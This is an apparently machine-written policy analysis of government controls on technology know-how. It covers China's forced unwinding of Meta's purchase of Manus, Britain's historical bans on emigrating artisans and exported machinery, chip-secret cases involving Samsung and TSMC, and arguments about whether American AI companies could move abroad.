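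The European Court's reasoning in *Bartik* also fits this case imperfectly. A rocket scientist could disclose a secret measurement in a short phone call, so keeping the scientist in the country achieved little. Teaching the training method may take months of working alongside others, and a ban that prevented this work might delay a competitor. A government could therefore argue more strongly that the ban would serve its purpose, but it would still have to show that the method mattered to national security and that secrecy duties or export controls were inadequate.

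The ban would also have to end when the knowledge was no longer useful. A training method could be out of date within a year or two, while Russia's restrictions lasted for five years or more. An engineer barred from advanced work for that long would lose much of the expertise the government wanted to keep. If the engineer stayed in the same job, the expertise would remain current, and the government would have the same reason to renew the ban every year.

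## Manus: a relocated AI company ordered to undo its sale

China used a takeover review and a travel restriction against Manus, an AI company that began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, and on 1 September Manus became independent again.

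### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who founded Manus, started a software business in Wuhan around 2015 and set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of the Manus agent, and Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025. Around 2023, well before the agent's release, the founders added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., which later became its official developer.

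The agent opened to invited users in March 2025 and quickly became popular. Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that spring and took a seat on the board. The company then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed most of its operations in China, where it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Some Chinese staff moved and others lost their jobs. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

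Many Chinese start-ups have made similar moves, a practice often called "Singapore-washing". Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that founders want foreign capital and looser rules on data, exports and investment, while keeping access to Chinese engineers, data and customers. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted some American investment in Chinese AI companies, which gives start-ups that want American money another reason to stop being Chinese companies. *Meta moves to unwind $2B Manus deal after Beijing's demand* reports that Senator John Cornyn criticised Manus's own American funding, questioning whether American capital should go to a company with its links to China.

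### The sale and the order to cancel it

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The parties never disclosed the price, which journalists put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said there would be no continuing Chinese ownership of Manus (Associated Press, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025). The purchase closed before the end of the month, according to O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta began building Manus's technology into its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*).

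China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese law. In March, Xiao and the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, went to Beijing to meet the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country (The Manila Times' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026)).

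It is uncertain whether this was a formal exit ban. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, and that the Commerce Ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter. If officials only advised the two men to stay, there may have been no written decision for them to challenge. Order No. 841, which allows exit bans for technology offences, took effect six months later, so it cannot have been the basis.

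On 27 April the planning commission announced in one sentence that the office for foreign investment security review had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no reasons. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

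### Returning the company to its old shareholders

Meta had to separate a business it had owned for four months. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase out the product. The founders were then looking for $1 billion towards a buyback. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named the Chinese technology group Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund as participants in a $2 billion plan.

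Undoing the sale also caused problems for customers. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus warned on 11 August that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the date of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to back it up.

Manus became independent on 1 September, with Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, in charge again. Caixin's *Manus Formally Resumes Independent Operation, Founding Team Back at the Helm* (2026) cites market sources who said that the earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, had paid Meta $2 billion for its shares in Manus. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can leave China again.

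In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China so that it could list in Hong Kong, but it will not begin the listing process before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). It plans to hire both in China and abroad (China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026)). Part of the company may therefore move back to China.

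The buyback was easier because Manus had grown. By June its annualized revenue was about $500 million, five times the level at the time of the sale. The October investment reportedly valued it at $4 billion, roughly twice what the old shareholders had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If the business had been failing, Beijing might have struggled to find anyone willing to refund Meta.

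Know-how is harder to return than shares. Xiaojing (2026) points out in *Manus Formally Resumes Independent Operation, Original Founders Continue to Lead* that when Manus resumed independent operation, it did not disclose how it and Meta had divided their intellectual property. Meta's engineers had worked with Manus's technology for months, and deleting files does not remove what they learned. Meta has since released its own agent app, Muse, but outsiders cannot tell whether it draws on that experience.

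### China's foreign investment security review

The review that Beijing used resembles CFIUS in purpose. Its present rules took effect in January 2021, and the planning commission and the Commerce Ministry lead it jointly. A foreign investor must file before making any investment in military fields, or before gaining control of a business in other sensitive fields, including key technologies and important information technology and internet services. Zhou explains that an investor without a majority of the shares still has control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

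The office has 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which it can extend. It can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. An investor that has already completed a prohibited deal must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal against the decision to a higher authority or in court.

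Meta closed the purchase within days of announcing it, which left no time for even the preliminary review unless the parties had filed earlier. Closing quickly did not protect them, because the office can also call in deals for review that nobody has reported to it.

The harder legal problem is that the Foreign Investment Law covers investment "within China", whereas Meta was an American company buying a Singaporean one. The law includes indirect investment, and Chambers reconstructs how officials may have used that word. On this reading, Manus was a single continuing project that began in Beijing, whichever company owned it later, and Meta gained control of that project through its purchase in Singapore. The decision's wording supports this reading because it refers to the "Manus project", not to shares in a named company.

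The reconstruction is plausible but incomplete, because the decision does not identify what remained in China in December 2025 for Meta to invest in. If China's office relied mainly on the company's history, it claimed broader authority than CFIUS has, since CFIUS generally could not review a foreign purchase of Northmere after Northmere had moved everything out of the United States. Zhou treats where the technology, team and data came from as decisive, and concludes that the business remained Chinese in character after moving to Singapore.

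### The laws that Beijing investigated

The Commerce Ministry had named several other bodies of law in January. Three could have applied to the way Manus left China:

| Law | What might have broken it |
|---|---|
| Technology export | Sending restricted technology from Beijing to Singapore without a licence |
| Data transfer | Sending important data or personal information from China abroad without meeting the legal requirements |
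| Outbound investment | Putting the Beijing company's money, technology or patents into the Singapore company without approval or filing |

The ministry has published no finding that Manus broke any of them. The case that Manus broke the technology export rules was uncertain because the export catalogue did not clearly cover AI agents. Chambers points out that the catalogue's entries on speech technology and AI interfaces apply only to products designed for Chinese and minority languages. The October 2026 draft of the catalogue would restrict some AI agents directly, but it came six months after the order.

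All three laws concern the mid-2025 move, and there is no public sign that officials tried to stop it at the time. They intervened only when Meta, an American company, bought the relocated firm. A penalty for an unlicensed export would also have left Meta as the owner, whereas the security review could undo the purchase. Order No. 837, in force since July 2026, may give officials a more direct basis for intervening next time, because it covers later sales of a Chinese investor's assets abroad.

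### What had left and what Beijing could still reach

By early 2026 nearly everything that made up Manus was outside China:

| Part of Manus | Where it was | Beijing's remaining hold |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Singapore | None over the register |
| Ownership | Meta | Influence over former shareholders with business in China |
| Code | Outside China, and partly built into Meta's products | Little over the copies; possible penalties for how they had left |
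| Staff | Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco | Little while they stayed abroad |
| Founders | Xiao and Ji in China from March | Direct control over their travel |

Manus's code, which directs AI models through a task, was probably the hardest part of the sale for Beijing to recover. Once Meta had a copy, Chinese officials could not check that every version had been deleted. The order could make Meta give up its right to the code, but Beijing had to rely on Meta to delete the files.

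The two founders were the only important part of the company that had returned to Chinese territory. They came back in response to a summons from officials, and neither has publicly explained why he complied. Both were living in a country where Chinese police could not detain them, so China had to rely on its influence over its people abroad before it could use its border controls.

### Why the parties complied

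A Chinese decision does not by itself cancel a share transfer in Singapore. Beijing would have needed help from courts or officials abroad to take the shares from Meta against its will. The investor website MarketBeat, in *Meta's Manus Mess*, doubts that Meta and Manus were strictly bound to obey. Meta had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), but the company did not test that claim in court. The legal explanation for the order therefore does not show why Meta obeyed it.

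Singapore did nothing to protect the company. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China's intervention had not broken local law and that a company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). In the Nexperia case, by contrast, the Dutch order failed at the Chinese plants partly because China protected managers who ignored it.

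The founders' position better explains why Manus cooperated. The travel restriction, imposed a month before the order, applied to the chief executive and the chief scientist. Zhou notes that Meta wanted the company's core talent as well as its technology. If Meta had defied Beijing, it might have had to run Manus without either man, and the two men might have faced penalties.

The founders could not return the company because they no longer owned it. Meta had the shares, the code and about a hundred other employees. It could have kept them and accepted the loss of two executives. Pressure on the founders made the purchase less valuable to Meta but did not force it to give the company up.

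Meta also had interests to protect. China blocks its main services, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. In its annual report for 2024, Meta put its revenue from China at about $18 billion, roughly 11% of the total. That annual revenue is about nine times the reported price of Manus. There is no public evidence that Beijing threatened this income, and Meta has not said why it complied. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* reports only that Meta chose not to fight.

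The $2 billion buyback made compliance even cheaper, and Beijing's influence over investors probably helped bring it about. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund depend on good relations with Chinese regulators, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were willing to cooperate. Benchmark had already received its money from the sale, and reports of the buyback do not name it among the buyers.

Meta's own interests seem the most important of these explanations, because only Meta could hand back the shares. The order specified what Meta had to do, and the founders' absence and the refund made it easier to comply. A buyer with no income from China would have had much less reason to agree. If it had refused, Beijing might have kept two founders in the country but lost the rest of the company.

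### The effect on other founders who moved

Chinese state media tried to reassure other companies. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* argued that the decision did not ban AI companies from going abroad. The distinction is real, since Manus still has its headquarters in Singapore and sells to users worldwide, but it lost the freedom to sell itself to an American company.

That freedom matters to founders and their investors because a sale to a large American company is one of the main ways to profit from a start-up. In January, the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) had already explained that the deal might alarm Beijing because other companies could use Chinese talent and policy support to build a product and then leave for the United States. Chambers likewise reads the decision as a warning to later founders.

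Officials also became stricter with companies that had not left. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering making AI companies seek approval before taking American investment, and that Moonshot AI and ByteDance had received warnings. China's securities regulator has also tightened its rules on "red chip" structures, in which an offshore holding company owns a Chinese business, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Companies had often used these structures to list shares abroad.

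Fortune describes the result as a bind for Chinese founders. If they stay, they give up American funding and chips, but moving no longer guarantees that they can sell. Zhou advises buyers to check before signing whether a deal needs a Chinese security review, even if the company has relocated. It is too early to tell how many founders have changed their plans.

The case may also encourage some founders to leave sooner. Manus had a Beijing company, Chinese offices and a working product before it moved, and each of these gave officials an argument that it was still Chinese. Officials would find it harder to make that argument about a team that registers in Singapore and writes its first code there, though its members might still have citizenship, relatives or investors in China. The decision sets no threshold for such ties, so even a founder who left years ago cannot be sure that a sale to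 an American buyer would stand.

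## Whether such controls have kept know-how at home

Meta gave back Manus's shares, but its engineers kept whatever they had learned. A control on know-how can succeed by preventing a transfer, delaying it or making it more expensive. Britain banned skilled artisans from working abroad from 1718 until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. South Korea and Taiwan have recently prosecuted engineers who passed on chipmakers' secrets.

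### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Parliament passed the first ban after John Law, a Scottish financier working for the French government, recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain, including workers' wives and apprentices, as Bensimon (2023) recounts in *Artisans Abroad*. The Act was aimed first at recruiters. According to a notice in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, anyone who enticed an artisan abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A second offence carried a year in prison and a fine of any amount the court chose. Another notice warned artisans already abroad that they had to return within six months if a British ambassador or consul told them to.

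Later laws covered more trades and equipment. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes on textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 Parliament also made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad. By then recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and artisans who emigrated could lose their property and nationality. Anyone caught exporting banned machinery lost it, paid £200 and went to prison for a year.

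The government prosecuted some recruiters. In 1798–99 a court tried the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates, who had allegedly told workers bound for France that they were going to Hamburg. But officials found it much harder to stop the workers. About 3,000 people a year left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and port officers had no reliable way to tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer.

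Some emigrants apparently lied under oath, though Jeremy found few documented cases. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got away without swearing falsely, and that he answered with a satirical line about oaths. According to Bensimon, the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, largely gave up trying to stop artisans from leaving after about 1807. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board suggested finding them government contracts instead.

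The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a business partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright. Slater memorised the design of Arkwright's water-powered cotton-spinning machines and sailed to the United States in 1789, aged 21. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, hired him to build working copies, and their mill became the first in the country to spin cotton by Arkwright's method. Americans had opened a cotton mill in Beverly, Massachusetts, two years before Slater arrived, but technical problems held it back.

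Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so Americans needed about twenty years to get a working version. The ban may explain part of that delay, but the United States also fought a war of independence in those years and had few investors in manufacturing. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy studied the Philadelphia region and concluded that market forces, technical constraints, and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer all shaped its timing.

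The historian J. R. Harris (*Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*) traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, smuggled workers and machines out of Lancashire, became a senior adviser to the French government and introduced the spinning jenny to France. Harris still thought the British laws had some effect, because French agents in Britain worried about arrest and the authorities sometimes caught their recruits.

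French employers had to pay heavily for British skill. From 1820 the ironmaster Georges Dufaud brought in about fifty British workers, mainly for puddling, a way of refining iron by stirring it in a furnace. His son Achille complained in 1823 that they cost far more than in Wales, even before the "huge expenses" of bringing them over, and that the company was getting the worst of them. Dufaud later told a French inquiry that his French workers still wasted more fuel and iron than the British. They had started at 22 to 25, whereas the British had learned the work as children. The legal risk of leaving Britain can explain only part of the extra pay, since workers would have wanted more money to move abroad even without a ban.

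In 1824 smugglers evading the machinery ban reportedly charged 15% to 20% of a machine's value to take it from England to northern France. A lace machine worth £500 would have cost £75 to £100 to smuggle. An English manufacturer who moved one to Calais could soon recover that cost by avoiding France's 30% to 35% tariff on imported lace. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's research, adds that exporters could buy insurance against discovery.

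Three lacemakers from Nottingham reputedly smuggled a machine to Calais in 1816, seven years after John Heathcoat patented the design. By 1832 France and Belgium had about 2,000 lace machines, according to one manufacturer's estimate, half as many as the English Midlands had in 1829. The leak created a serious competitor, but Nottingham still led the world in machine-made lace until the mid-twentieth century.

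Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from June 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery, which the Board of Trade could waive by licence. The Board received 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843 and refused only 10%. The policy was now contradictory, because an engineer could go to France and build a machine that an employer could not send there without a licence. William Huskisson, the Board's president, had argued that the emigration ban kept artisans abroad, because many would have come home in bad times if they had not feared punishment. Jeremy concludes that over the whole period the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

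### Samsung's memory chips and CXMT

In September 2016 a Samsung researcher copied key details of a manufacturing process by hand into a 12-page notebook. The researcher was about to join ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese competitor that had started business that June. The process was for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and the South Korean government had designated it a national core technology. Samsung's plan for the process set out about 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each, according to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026), which relies on the prosecution's investigation and court testimony.

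Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* cites leaked court documents on "Project Hefei", CXMT's alleged development plan. CXMT reportedly first tried to make the chips in August 2016 from what its recruits collectively remembered. It planned to obtain Samsung's process document in September and hire key engineers in October. If the prosecution is right, even a group of experienced engineers could not easily reconstruct hundreds of exact settings from memory. The document would also have been less useful without the engineers, which may be why the plan called for both.

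The courts reached their main verdicts almost ten years after the leak. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced a former Samsung manager named Kim to six years and four months in prison and fined him 200 million won, or about $145,000 (Miami Herald, *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*). His prison term was four months longer than the one from an earlier appeal because the Supreme Court had sent the case back, ruling that accomplices commit a separate crime each time they pass secrets to one another (Financial News, *Supreme Court of Korea Cracks Down*, 2026).

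In a related case, another former Samsung employee, Jeon, was sentenced to seven years in prison. Pakistan Today's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that CXMT had paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) over six years. At an appeal hearing in September, a former Samsung manager convicted over the leak admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that CXMT had used Samsung's process, according to *100% Samsung's* (Chae, 2026).

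Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process, more than 500 times what Jeon received. Financial News reports that CXMT offered Samsung's key staff two to four times their pay, and that some development managers received up to 3 billion won. Paying dozens of people that much would still have cost far less than repeating the research. PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment* reports that the judges in Jeon's case asked whether Samsung had paid its own employees enough to keep its secrets.

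Prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone and that the eventual damage to the South Korean economy would be tens of trillions, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. They also found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, which made it the fourth-largest producer. Samsung's secrets do not explain all of this growth, because CXMT also bought patents formerly owned by the German company Qimonda and hired people from Taiwan and the American chipmaker Micron.

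Jeon testified that the leak had let CXMT skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). But the plan for Project Hefei was to begin production in August 2018, and prosecutors say CXMT achieved mass production seven years after its founding, or about 2023. The difficulty of the work presumably caused much of the delay. South Korean law can hardly have caused it, because prosecutors did not charge Kim until 2024.

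The prosecutions have not stopped the recruiting. In November 2026 the South Korean newspaper Edaily reported that Chinese chipmakers were still aggressively hiring engineers with experience abroad, and that companies could protect documents much more easily than what their engineers knew. Some engineers offer secrets to improve their chances of getting a job. In August the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor technology while looking for work with Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026).

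Son and colleagues want courts to be able to ban the use of leaked technology before prosecutors bring charges, since a prison sentence years later does not undo the leak. A South Korean court could enforce such a ban against people and companies with something to lose in South Korea, but it could do little to stop a production line in China.

### Two cases from Taiwan

An employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary downloaded about 900 confidential documents shortly before leaving for UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC tried to use them to develop DRAM with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Son and colleagues note that UMC admitted stealing trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine in the United States, but a court acquitted Jinhua.

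Jinhua still did not become a major DRAM producer. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department required a licence for American exports to it. Jinhua lost access to essential chipmaking equipment, and its plans for mass production stalled. The Micron documents had already left, so it was the equipment control that held Jinhua back. CXMT faced no such control in its early years and could use Samsung's process.

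Taiwan's most severe sentences so far concern TSMC's 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced ways of making chips. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. According to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, he met a former colleague at TSMC's headquarters in August 2023, and the colleague opened a file of trade secrets on a work laptop. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that three other engineers received six, three and two years, and that all could appeal.

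The court also fined Tokyo Electron 150 million Taiwan dollars ($4.8 million), according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. This was the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. The fine is small for a large equipment maker, but the company also depends on TSMC as a customer. The verdict came less than three years after the meeting, far sooner than in South Korea's Samsung case, though the secrets had already reached a supplier's employee.

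### Prevention, delay and price

None of these cases is a clear success at preventing a transfer. The evidence for delay and higher prices is better, though still uneven:

| Case | Did controls prevent the transfer? | Did they delay its use? | Did they make it more expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British artisans, 1718–1824 | No | Possibly, by an unknown amount | Yes, by making recruitment risky |
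| British machinery, until 1843 | No | Possibly, by an unknown amount | Yes, by 15% to 20% on one route in 1824 |
| Samsung's process at CXMT | No | No clear sign | Probably a little, through the risk of prison |
| Micron's documents at UMC and Jinhua | No | Yes, through controls on equipment | Yes, a $60 million fine for UMC |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | No | Unclear | Yes, through prison terms and a fine |

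A higher price keeps technology at home only if it deters the people trying to get it. A 20% charge for smuggling would stop a buyer who expected to gain 10% from a machine, but not one who expected to double the investment. Controls are therefore weakest for the most valuable know-how. Few employers would give up a billion-dollar process to avoid paying a few engineers an extra million dollars each.

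These cases are not a fair sample, because compliance leaves no record. An engineer who turns down a foreign offer for fear of prison does not appear in court records, and historians cannot count the British mechanics who considered moving to France but stayed in Lancashire. Controls may therefore have prevented more transfers than the table shows. They may also have failed more often, since undetected leaks are not prosecuted.

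Counting everyone who stayed would not show whether a control worked, because many people never want to leave. Most of the leading Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States, although no exit ban kept them there. Measuring a control's effect would require comparing similar people or firms with and without it. The British licence records come closer to this than most evidence because they include refusals as well as approvals, but they leave out exporters who smuggled their machines without applying.

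### When a firm should leave early

Controls may also drive away the firms they are meant to keep. A founder who expects the government to block a move abroad once the company becomes important has a reason to leave while it is still small. The country would then lose a company that might otherwise have stayed for years.

A small model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a start-up would eventually be worth *V* if it operated abroad, but only *v* if its government kept it at home. If it waits, the government will hold it with probability *p*. If it moves now, it will certainly get away but must pay an extra cost *c*, perhaps because it loses staff or customers. Waiting is worth *V − p(V − v)* on average, and leaving early is worth *V − c*. Leaving early therefore pays when:

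*p(V − v) > c*

If *V* is 10, *v* is 6 and *c* is 0.4, being held would cost the company 4, and the threshold for *p* is 0.4 ÷ 4, or 10%:

| Chance of being held later | Average loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.4 | Either |
| 25% | 1.0 | Leave early |

With these numbers, a government that raised the chance of holding a firm from 5% to 25% would prompt the founders to leave early. It could try to keep them by making the company more valuable at home, for example by improving access to computing power, customers or investors. If *v* rose from 6 to 9, the founders would leave early only if they thought the chance of being held was above 40%.

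The model assumes that the founders care only about the average result and prefer to end up abroad. It does not apply to a company that would be worth just as much at home.

### Why young firms often stay

The usual reply is that a young firm can rarely leave at so low a cost, because it may depend on engineers from local universities, investors who know the founders, and customers who will try an unfinished product. If moving early cost 2 instead of 0.4, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. If it cost more than 4, leaving early would not be worthwhile in this example, even if the government were certain to stop the company from leaving later.

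The English lacemakers in Calais had similar ties. They chose to settle close to Britain, where many of their relatives lived and where they got cotton, machine parts, patterns and news of technical improvements. France also already had a large market for their lace. Manus had depended on Chinese engineers too, and it built its product before it moved to Singapore.

Manus also shows that moving early does not guarantee escape, which the simple model leaves out. Let *q* be the chance that the home government can still hold a company that has already left. Leaving early is then worthwhile only when *(p − q)(V − v) > c*. If *q* is 5%, the threshold for *p* in the first example rises from 10% to 15%. If moving does not change the chance of being held, the founders pay the cost of leaving and gain nothing.

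China's order to undo the sale to Meta probably raised founders' estimates of *q*. Soon afterwards, *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that Chinese founders were cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise American and European money. This suggests the order deterred some departures, at least at first. But the newsletter gives no figures, and some founders may only have postponed their plans until the rules became clearer.

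The evidence that controls are driving people out early is no stronger. Bloomberg's warning about the effect of China's travel restrictions, which Internetua summarised in September, was a prediction that would take years to test. Students who decide never to start a company in China are almost impossible to count because, unlike founders who cancel a move, they have no company or investors who might talk to journalists.

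The early-departure argument is more convincing for individuals than for firms. A new graduate has no team to relocate and no customers to lose, so *c* is low, and officials probably have no reason yet to stop them from leaving. The graduate may already be abroad by the time their knowledge is valuable enough to control.

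## The argument that American AI companies cannot leave

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argued that the president could easily stop a large AI developer from leaving the United States and probably would. Woodruff was considering companies that wanted to escape the government's leverage because of democratic backsliding, official retaliation or strict federal regulation.

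The argument has five steps. To become independent, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The president can block the chips and the payments without asking Congress. The company could not move in secret. If it abandoned its American assets, it would fall behind its competitors. Finally, Washington has enough political will to stop the move. Readers of the essay disputed several of these steps, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic tested two of their objections.

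### Moving the company but renting American computers

One reader pointed out that many AI developers do not run their own data centres. A company could move to Europe and keep renting computers in the United States, so it would have no chips to export.

Woodruff argues that a company relying on American cloud providers has not escaped US control, because the government can still enforce restrictions through those providers. If Northmere moved its headquarters to London but kept renting servers in Virginia, officials could order the provider to cut it off. The company might even be worse off, since the export rules would treat its new British parent as a foreign person.

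The objection does defeat the broader claim that AI companies cannot leave. A company that only wanted lower taxes or different courts might not mind that the US government still had power over its computers. Woodruff shows that such a company would still depend on the United States, but not that it would have to stay there.

### Blocking chips, money and weights without Congress

Woodruff relies on two powers the president already has. Export controls can block shipments of chips abroad, and the emergency powers act can block payments involving foreigners, which a company could hardly avoid if it set up abroad.

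The essay also said that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. A reader replied that export controls did not seem to cover AI weights. In practice the reader was right, because the Commerce Department had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that covered them.

The June order weakened this objection considerably. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models three days after their release. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department's letter expressly covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A company that can lawfully send its weights abroad may therefore need a licence to do so later the same day.

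But Commerce soon withdrew the requirement and has since repealed the rule that listed weights generally. As of December 2026, a developer that has received no letter can probably copy its weights to London without breaking the export rules. Woodruff's statement would be more accurate if it said that moving the weights could become illegal within hours.

If the company moved its weights to London before the government sent a letter, the letter would not bring them back. The government would have to rely on its hold over the chips, the money and the next model. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can track machines by serial number but not software. That is a serious objection to controls on models, but it supports Woodruff's emphasis on chips.

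Several years earlier Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, had guessed the opposite, that large American companies could mostly leave their country but large Chinese ones could not. Stein-Perlman admitted to knowing too little law to be confident. A large company might flee regulation or nationalisation by securing another state's promise not to expropriate it and then moving its hardware there.

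The guess still describes the formal law fairly well. China requires approval or filing for many investments abroad, while no general American law requires a company to ask before it moves its seat. Woodruff's argument is about what the president could do after learning of the plan. The two disagree most about hardware. In Stein-Perlman's scenario the company takes its computers with it, while Woodruff argues that it would need a licence to do so and would not get one.

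### Why a secret move would fail

Woodruff thinks a company could not finish moving before the government reacted, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan and the company would have to transfer large sums of money.

Chips would be even harder to hide. Smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand, whereas a leading developer uses the equivalent of a million or more. Moving the 1.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would take more than 550 shipments of 3,000 chips each. The chips are also concentrated in a few data centres, which officials can watch. Woodruff adds that the government plans to verify the location of AI chips and that Nvidia has built the technology to do it. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would also risk penalties.

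None of this applies to the weights, which a few employees could copy without visibly changing the data centre. Woodruff replies that using the copy would expose it, because a very capable model would appear abroad without the training run needed to produce it, and the government could then arrest the company's leaders. The threat of arrest would deter a company from copying its weights while they were under control, but would be much weaker against one that had copied them lawfully before any letter arrived.

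### What the company would leave behind

A desperate company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Woodruff thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. How much it would lose depends largely on where the world's AI chips are.

Countries other than the United States and China had only about a tenth of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, according to the latest national shares in Epoch AI's cluster data. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the May 2025 shares still hold, these countries together have the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, about as much as OpenAI alone uses. A departing company of that size would need nearly every AI chip in these countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf and Japan, and those chips are already in use.

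American capacity is also concentrated in a few places. Thirteen large data centres in the United States account for about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the country, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that figure counts small server halls and giant AI campuses equally.

Woodruff found no good estimates of where each leading developer's compute is, but better data has since appeared. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. Its *Geopolitics of AI* links to a database, updated in November, that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are. But a country's chip total does not show whose models run there, so the share of each developer's compute that is in the United States remains uncertain.

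One reader objected that over two years or more, today's chips hardly matter compared with where companies install new ones. The growth figures support this. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued for two more years, capacity would be about eleven times as large, and today's chips would make up only 9% of it.

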